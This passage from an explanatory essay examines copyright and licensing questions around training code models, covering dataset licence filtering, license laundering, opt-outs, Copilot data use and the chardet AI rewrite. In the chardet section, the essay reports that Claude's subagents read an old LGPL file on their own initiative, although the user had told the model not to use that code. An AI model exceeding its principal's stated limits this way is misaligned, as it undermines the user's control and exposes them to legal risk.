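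Cummins and colleagues then trained a version to translate assembly back into compiler representation. They checked the output by converting it to assembly again, which worked in 45% of cases and reproduced the original assembly exactly in 14%. This translation does not recover Varga's C file or her comment about the slow morning. But a compiled copy can infringe without its comments, so a model that returned long stretches of her program in assembly would raise the same legal question as one that returned the source.

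Names stripped from a program can also be partly recovered. *BLens* (Benoit, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to suggest names for functions in stripped programs. On unfamiliar projects, the model scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct words and penalises wrong ones. For a function called `time`, it suggested `print_date`. Such names describe what the code does but do not identify who wrote it.

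### Notices and licence terms

The absence of a notice, which is used as a defence in the instruction-level argument, could support a claim in the Ninth Circuit. The court left open the input theory, under which a company is liable for removing notices while preparing its training data. Varga's notice was in an existing copy of her file but is missing from the blocks.

Ordinary compilation is a poor basis for such a claim. Every compiler discards comments, programmers who publish source code expect this, and companies that ship compiled programs usually put the notices in a separate file, so a court would probably not see an intention to remove anything. A deliberate extra step, such as running a script that deletes names and file paths so that the data identifies nobody, is a better basis. If the company explains that it did this to avoid copyright claims, that explanation is evidence of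 its intention. The developer would still have to show that the company had reason to expect the removal to help or hide an infringement. That is very difficult if the model only outputs a number of clock cycles, and easier if it writes code.

The licences also apply beyond source code. Version 3 of the GPL defines object code as "any non-source form of a work", so its duty to supply the source covers compiler representation and assembly too. For *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026), researchers compiled code from The Stack and from the GNU project's repositories, whose programs mostly carry the GPL. They split the results into functions and openly released the datasets along with a model. The GPL allows such a release if it follows the licence's terms, which still apply after compilation to each function long enough to contain protected code.

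### What researchers do with licensed programs

People who build datasets of whole compiled programs have shown the same concern. ComPile contains LLVM IR from production software in five languages, equivalent to about 1.4 trillion tokens. For the public version, Grossman and colleagues kept only projects under the MIT, Apache 2.0 and two BSD licences, and distributed the licence texts and a record of each project's origin with the data. The licence filter cut the collection from 853 GB to 602 GB, and the part written in C, where copyleft is common, from 8 GB to 2 GB. They also kept any debug information the builds produced, which can include the names of variables and source files, so the data cannot be described as non-identifying.

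*ASSEMBLAGE* (Liu, Saul and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automatically downloads and compiles GitHub projects. It produced about 890,000 Windows programs and 428,000 Linux ones, but the team released only those built from repositories that clearly state a licence, which were 11% of the Windows programs and nearly half of the Linux ones. For the rest, they offer "recipes", lists of repositories and compiler settings from which others can rebuild the data. Sharing a recipe does not distribute any code, but everyone who follows one makes new copies and needs a legal justification for them. The released database includes function names, links between machine code and source lines, and the address of each repository, which leads to the author's GitHub profile.

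Liu and colleagues also report that researchers who study Windows programs almost always share processed measurements and withhold the programs because of licensing problems. Benoit and colleagues made a similar choice with BLens, which used data from Debian, a Linux distribution. They published embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent each function, but withheld the compiled programs because, they said, version 3 of the GPL would require them to distribute the source code too. The GPL would have let them publish the programs with directions to the source code on a server, so the obstacle was mainly practical. They treated the GPL as covering the programs but not the numbers computed from them, which is the closest that practice comes to the instruction-level argument. That is probably right, provided nobody can recover a substantial part of the code from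 the numbers.

Ithemal is the only one of these projects that trains solely on short blocks, and its description of data collection mentions no licence filter. The projects that did filter by licence were distributing whole programs, where licences clearly matter. Their filtering is therefore weak evidence that a company needs to do the same if it keeps its data private and trains only on fragments.

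### Instruction-answer pairs

Developers of code models also use "instruction" to mean a task in plain language, such as "write a ring buffer in C". Models learn to do what users ask by training on instruction-answer pairs, which combine such a task with a solution. Unlike a machine instruction, the answer is usually a complete function, with the names, structure and wording its author chose.

The legal position depends on where the answers in the training data came from. One dataset, CommitPackFT, consists of changes that programmers made to permissively licensed GitHub projects, with the message describing each change used as the instruction. The answers are those programmers' code, and pairing it with an instruction does not change who owns it. Other developers have a model write the answers. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) describes how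 the makers of StarCoder2 Instruct took functions from The Stack, extracted programming concepts from them, and had the base model write new tasks, solutions and tests, keeping only the solutions that passed. This produces mostly new code, but the model learned from public repositories and could reproduce code from them.

Hanmongkolchai's experiment borrows a method from hardware cloning. One team of engineers studies a rival's product and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the product builds a new one from the specification. Phoenix Technologies used this method to clone the basic software of the IBM PC. In the experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the first team's place. It received a program and a requested change, and was told to add detailed comments explaining how to make the change, but no code. A weaker model then made the change by following the comments.

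He tested this on 105 Python editing problems, with 20 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that passed all the tests when the request was detailed. Gemini alone passed 57.66%.

| Weaker model | Its training data | Alone | With Gemini's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | Openly licensed text and code | 9.14% | 21.24% |
| StarCoder2 Instruct | Permissively licensed and unlicensed code | 35.10% | 42.05% |
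| Phi-4 | Undisclosed | 54.71% | 68.67% |

All three improved, and Phi-4 overtook Gemini. But Comma, which has the cleanest training data of the three, still failed almost four times out of five. Hanmongkolchai does not claim that the method always meets the legal requirements that made the original technique work. He applied it while the models were answering, not during training. A developer could, however, collect the comments and solutions and train on them as instruction-answer pairs.

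The human method has legal value because the second team has never seen the original work and so cannot copy it. It is harder to establish that a model was not trained on a work. In an early trial, Hanmongkolchai asked for the fast inverse square root, a routine made famous by the GPL-licensed source code of *Quake III*. GPT-4o mini wrote the comments, which mentioned a "magic number" but did not give it. StarCoder2 supplied the number, 0x5F3759DF, exactly as in the game. The number can only have come from StarCoder2's own training, so the model had evidently been exposed to the routine, even though its makers had tried to exclude copyleft code. A single constant is too little to infringe, and the rest of the answer differed from the original more than the model's unaided version did.

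Expression can also pass through the comments. In one published example, Gemini's comment on a task to check a password for special characters suggested a particular string of fourteen characters, and all three weaker models used that string. Copyright doesn't protect a list of punctuation marks, but a comment that described every function and message in Varga's program could carry over much of her design in the same way. She could then argue that the new program copied the design itself, as Computer Associates argued unsuccessfully in *Altai*.

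Comma did not produce the *Quake* constant. Given the same comments, it wrote a function that did not work, and it did no better without them. A developer who followed Hanmongkolchai's method with a much better model of this kind would have a good answer to a copyleft claim, but would still have to deal with the notices that permissive licences require.

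## What control developers have over the use of their code

Courts have so far given developers little control over the use of their code in AI training. Most of the control developers have comes from dataset builders who select code by licence or remove it on request, and from settings that companies choose to offer. Developers themselves decide only the terms they publish under and the contributions they accept.

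### Choosing training code by licence

BigCode released The Stack in October 2022 as an alternative to training on all public code. It cloned 137 million GitHub repositories and could find no licence in 82% of them. Keeping only permissively licensed files cut the data in 30 programming languages from about 29 TB to 3.1 TB. The paper *The Stack* reports that small models trained on the permissive Python code matched published results for Codex, but that training on all the Python code gave much better results. In the first release, BigCode mislabelled three weak copyleft licences (MPL, LGPL and EPL) as permissive, and it withdrew the affected files after somebody pointed this out.

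The Stack v2 loosened the rule by adding files with no licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) instead collected 8 TB of text and code that is in the public domain or openly licensed. They used it to train Comma, the model that Hanmongkolchai later tested. Comma did much better on coding tasks than earlier models of the same size and training budget. Qwen3 8B, which had at least 18 times as much training data, beat Comma on most of the benchmarks. A developer of small models can therefore avoid unlicensed code without losing much performance, but nobody has shown this for models as strong as the leading commercial ones.

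Developers may still go uncredited when a model is trained only on permissively licensed code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) states that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, because it could not guarantee that a model's users would credit anyone. That cannot be literally right, since the MIT licence requires a notice and The Stack's own terms require downloaders to honour attribution clauses. Kandpal and colleagues explain more accurately that it is fairly easy to give credit when redistributing a dataset, but that tracing a model's output to the files behind it is still a research problem. BigCode offers a partial remedy, a search tool that finds training files matching a piece of generated code, but it helps Varga only if the user runs the search.

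### How a copied file loses its licence

If a developer publishes a file under the GPL and someone else copies it into a project under the MIT licence, a dataset builder who relies on the nearest licence file will label the copy MIT. The two files are identical, and nothing in either shows which came first. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". They dropped several sources because of it, but for code they relied on the licence labels in The Stack v2, so any errors in those labels carried over into their dataset.

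Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, measured the overlap between copyleft code and six public training datasets. They downloaded GitHub repositories under the GPL or the Affero GPL and computed a hash of every file in the repositories and the datasets. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if any character changes. Of the 514 million files in the datasets, 38 million (7.4%) were exact copies of files in the copyleft repositories. The Stack contained 16.1 million of these copies, which made up 6.1% of its files. The share was lower in GitHub-Code (4.8%), although its builders had not filtered by licence.

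The 38 million figure may overstate how much copyleft code the datasets contain. A GPL project may lawfully include MIT code, so many of the matches could be permissive files that copyleft projects had borrowed. The datasets also overlap, so some files are counted more than once. Opening comments are better evidence, and about 16 million files across the six datasets began with one naming the GPL or the Affero GPL, including two million in The Stack. But the audit misses altered copies, because even a change in indentation changes a file's hash.

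*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) used World of Code, an archive covering nearly all public repositories and their histories, to find the project where each file in The Stack v2 first appeared. Of 583 million files, 90 million occurred in more than one project. The Stack v2 attributed 61 million of those to a project other than the original. The kind of licence was usually the same in both projects, but for 22 million files it differed.

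| Label in The Stack v2 | Licence of the original project | Files | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None | 10.3 million | Nobody had permission to reuse the code |
| None | Permissive | 9.3 million | Users have more permission than they think |
| None | Restrictive | 1.9 million | The file should probably not be in the dataset |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.0 million | The same, and users may think an MIT notice is enough |

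The last two rows add up to 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of the dataset. This is a better estimate of mislabelled copyleft code than the 6% for the first version, because it leaves out permissive files that GPL projects had borrowed. It still assumes that the earliest public copy is the original and that each file has the same licence as the project around it, which is not always true. A company that trains on the dataset in good faith has no easy way to identify the mislabelled files.

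### Opting out

BigCode also lets developers ask for their code to be removed from its dataset, The Stack. A website called "Am I in The Stack" shows which of a user's repositories the dataset contains and prepares a removal request, which the user sends from the GitHub account that owns them.

Few people have used BigCode's opt-out process. *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on BigCode's first model, reports nine requests covering 299 repositories, 161 of which were already excluded from the dataset because they lacked a permissive licence. By the time BigCode trained StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed 22,066 files belonging to 91 users and organisations, roughly one file in 30,000.

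These numbers are weak evidence of whether developers consent, because most have probably never heard of the dataset. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 50 people. None of the interviewees wanted to opt out, but the team had recruited them through research organisations and open-data events. Of the people who did opt out, some said BigCode should have asked first, and others said it was unfair to use their code without payment. Some feared legal liability if a model's output could be traced to them, and others thought their code was too poor to learn from.

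A request to remove code from The Stack, BigCode's training dataset, covers only the repositories a developer controls, so copies of her code in other people's repositories can stay in. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that open source licences allow such copying and that the copies are hard to remove. A list of file hashes would catch exact copies but not edited ones. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. Its terms require them to move to the newest version, but BigCode has no practical means of checking that they do.

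An opt-out also leaves trained models as they are. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights θ according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇Lₜ(θₜ),

where η is the step size and ∇Lₜ shows how the error on the current batch of text changes with each weight. If Varga's file is in batch 1,000, it shifts the weights slightly, and the software then computes every later adjustment from the shifted weights. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model took a million steps and saw its data about five times. Nobody can undo her file's effect by subtracting one adjustment, because it has influenced all the later ones.

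Retraining the model without the file would remove it. But StarCoder's base model took 320,256 GPU-hours on 512 GPUs, or about 26 days, and a model developer will not repeat that for each request. Researchers are working on ways of removing information from a trained model that need less computation, but Hughes and colleagues described the removal of specific information as an open problem, and Katzy and colleagues thought no method had been shown to be foolproof. In practice, an opt-out affects the next model, if its developer uses the updated dataset. In the meantime, an output filter can stop the current model from repeating the file.

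### Sessions with coding assistants

Code can also reach a training set through the tools a developer uses. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from Copilot sessions to train its models unless the user opts out. This applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as are students and teachers who get Pro free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. GitHub collects prompts, outputs, code snippets, file names, repository structures and feedback, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

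GitHub trains on what reaches Copilot, not on the stored contents of private repositories. But an assistant sends relevant code to a server, so a long session could expose much of a private project.

The person using Copilot controls the setting, but may not own the code. If Varga hires a contractor who opens her private repository with a personal Pro plan and has not opted out, the contractor's sessions can supply her code for training without her knowledge. Employers can deal with this by contract. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, for example, bars staff from using personal plans on the university's code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval.

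This is one of the more effective controls for a developer working alone, because changing the setting once covers all her later sessions. The setting does not cover her public repositories.

### Licence terms that forbid training

A developer can also ban AI training in her licence, but the licence is then not open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences, requires them to allow use of the program in any field. Its definition gives business and genetic research as examples, and machine learning is plainly another. The Free Software Foundation's definition similarly includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Both organisations adopted these rules so that users would not have to check each author's list of disapproved activities.

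Adding the ban to the GPL is no easier. Version 3 lets recipients remove any "further restriction" attached to it, although in *Neo4j v. PureThink* (2020) a federal judge in California held that they could not remove one imposed by the original copyright owner. Developers who contribute to someone else's GPL project cannot add such a restriction.

A licence clause banning AI training achieves less than developers hope. If training is fair use, anyone who has not agreed to the ban can ignore it, though in the EU an express ban may count as a reservation of rights. A dataset builder who accepts only recognised permissive licences would leave the code out. The Stack v2 also accepts files with no licence, however, so it might include the file if its detection tool failed to recognise a custom clause. The standard GPL would keep the code out more reliably. The ban also discourages adoption, because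 many companies and Linux distributions accept only licences they already know.

BigCode restricts how people may use its models. It released StarCoder under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as generating malware, so the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

The Initiative's definition of open source AI, published in October 2024, gives developers some transparency about training data but no right to keep their code out of it. It requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. While the definition was in draft, Reda defended this approach, arguing for describing data instead of republishing it. He added that relying on public domain works would not make a dataset safe to publish, because a work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright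 in another. Critics can fairly reply that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its training data. A good description of the data would show Varga whether her repository was a likely source, which is more than most commercial developers disclose.

### Rewriting a copyleft program: the chardet case

None of these measures helps if somebody can use AI to write a new version of a copyleft program and release it on other terms. This happened in March 2026 with chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a text file uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by adapting code from Mozilla, and it was licensed under the LGPL. That licence had kept it out of Python's standard library, and *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) explains that changing a licence usually requires every contributor's consent. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, had Anthropic's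 Claude rewrite it from scratch in five days and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence.

Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to relicense chardet. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Pilgrim as saying that the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and that a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard published his transcripts and a detailed defence. He had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to use GPL or LGPL code, but in *chardet rewrite controversy* he concedes that the separation was imperfect. Claude had learned chardet in training and could describe its design from memory, with some errors. He also deliberately showed it a few files that he said he had written himself or almost entirely himself. Two days after the detection engine was finished, Claude's subagents read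 a 567-line file from the old version on their own initiative, to match its interface. By his count, he had written 510 of those lines and Pilgrim 32.

Blanchard's strongest evidence is the comparison of the two versions. JPlag, the plagiarism detector that Colombo and colleagues used on Java methods, found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7, and a maximum of 1.3%. The three matching passages were import statements, command-line setup and a list of short values. Most earlier releases scored above 80% against their predecessors. Blanchard also points out that Git attributes no line of version 7 to Pilgrim, but this proves little, because Git attributes each line to whoever committed it, even if that person paraphrased somebody else's.

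Low textual similarity does not prove that a program isn't a derivative. Corbet observes that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, though most people would call it a derivative. Under the relevant test, from *Altai*, copyright also protects a program's structure to some extent. Blanchard argues that the structure differs too. The old program ran many detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running score, whereas the new one passes the text through twelve stages that progressively eliminate candidates. Independently written detectors at Google and Mozilla use similar techniques.

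On this evidence, version 7 probably does not infringe Pilgrim's copyright. He can easily prove access to the old code, but access matters only if protected expression survives in the new version. Reading the old file does not breach the LGPL either, because the licence does not restrict private copying. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis so far for requiring version 7 to be released under the LGPL and knew of nobody who had identified surviving "copyrightable expressive material". No court appears to have ruled on the dispute.

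The case is a poor guide to other rewrites because Blanchard knew the problem well, wanted a different design and recorded what he did. Someone who told an agent to reword Varga's program file by file would probably produce a derivative work. They would be unlikely to publish the transcripts, though, so Varga would have to prove copying from the resulting code.

Even lawful rewriting weakens copyleft, because companies have often complied with the GPL when writing a replacement would have cost more. They have less reason to comply when a rewrite that once took months takes days. Some objectors cared more about Blanchard's use of the library's existing name. He kept it so that users, who download the library 130 million times a month, would get the faster version automatically. Copyright does not protect names, so a project that wants to keep control of its name needs a trademark and control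 of the account that publishes its releases.

### Who owns AI-written code

US copyright law requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give people enough control over a model's output to make them its authors. People can hold copyright in what they write themselves, in their creative changes to the output, and in an original arrangement of it. Blanchard said that he had not written version 7 by hand but had designed, reviewed and revised it closely. It is uncertain how much of the code this work makes him the author of. He later moved the library to 0BSD, a licence with no conditions, and said the change "sidesteps the question".

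A licence can impose conditions only because copying the code without permission would infringe copyright. If nobody owns the code, anyone can copy it without accepting the terms. Suppose a developer publishes a 10,000-line library under the GPL, and an AI agent wrote 8,000 of those lines from her prompts. A company copies a module of 1,500 lines, of which she wrote 100. She can claim infringement only of those 100 lines, and perhaps of the way she arranged the module. The company can replace those 100 lines in an afternoon and keep the rest without publishing its own source code. She would also have to show which lines she wrote, and ordinary Git records won't help if she committed the agent's work under her own name.

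Losing copyright control over code affects copyleft much more than other ways of releasing software. A developer who chose the MIT licence loses only the power to require a notice. A company that sells closed software can still keep its AI-written source secret and bind its customers by contract. Copyleft has no such fallback, because it depends on publishing the source and using copyright to make others publish theirs. An AI rewrite can therefore remove a program from the GPL's terms, and the GPL may be hard to enforce on a program written by AI.

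### Rules on AI-written contributions

Some projects refuse AI-written code. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted for a ban in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, followed in 2025. Like many projects, it requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code under its licence, and it adopted the ban because its maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly certify this for a model's output. The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted patches, but a person must sign them off and take responsibility for them.

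A ban on AI-generated contributions reduces the risk of a project taking in somebody else's licensed code, and it keeps the project's own code human-written, which makes the licence easier to enforce. It does not stop anyone from training a model on that code. It also depends on contributors' honesty, because maintainers cannot reliably tell which lines a model wrote. Requiring disclosure is less strict but may work better for a copyleft project, because contributors have less reason to hide their use of AI and the project gains a record of which code it can still claim as its own.
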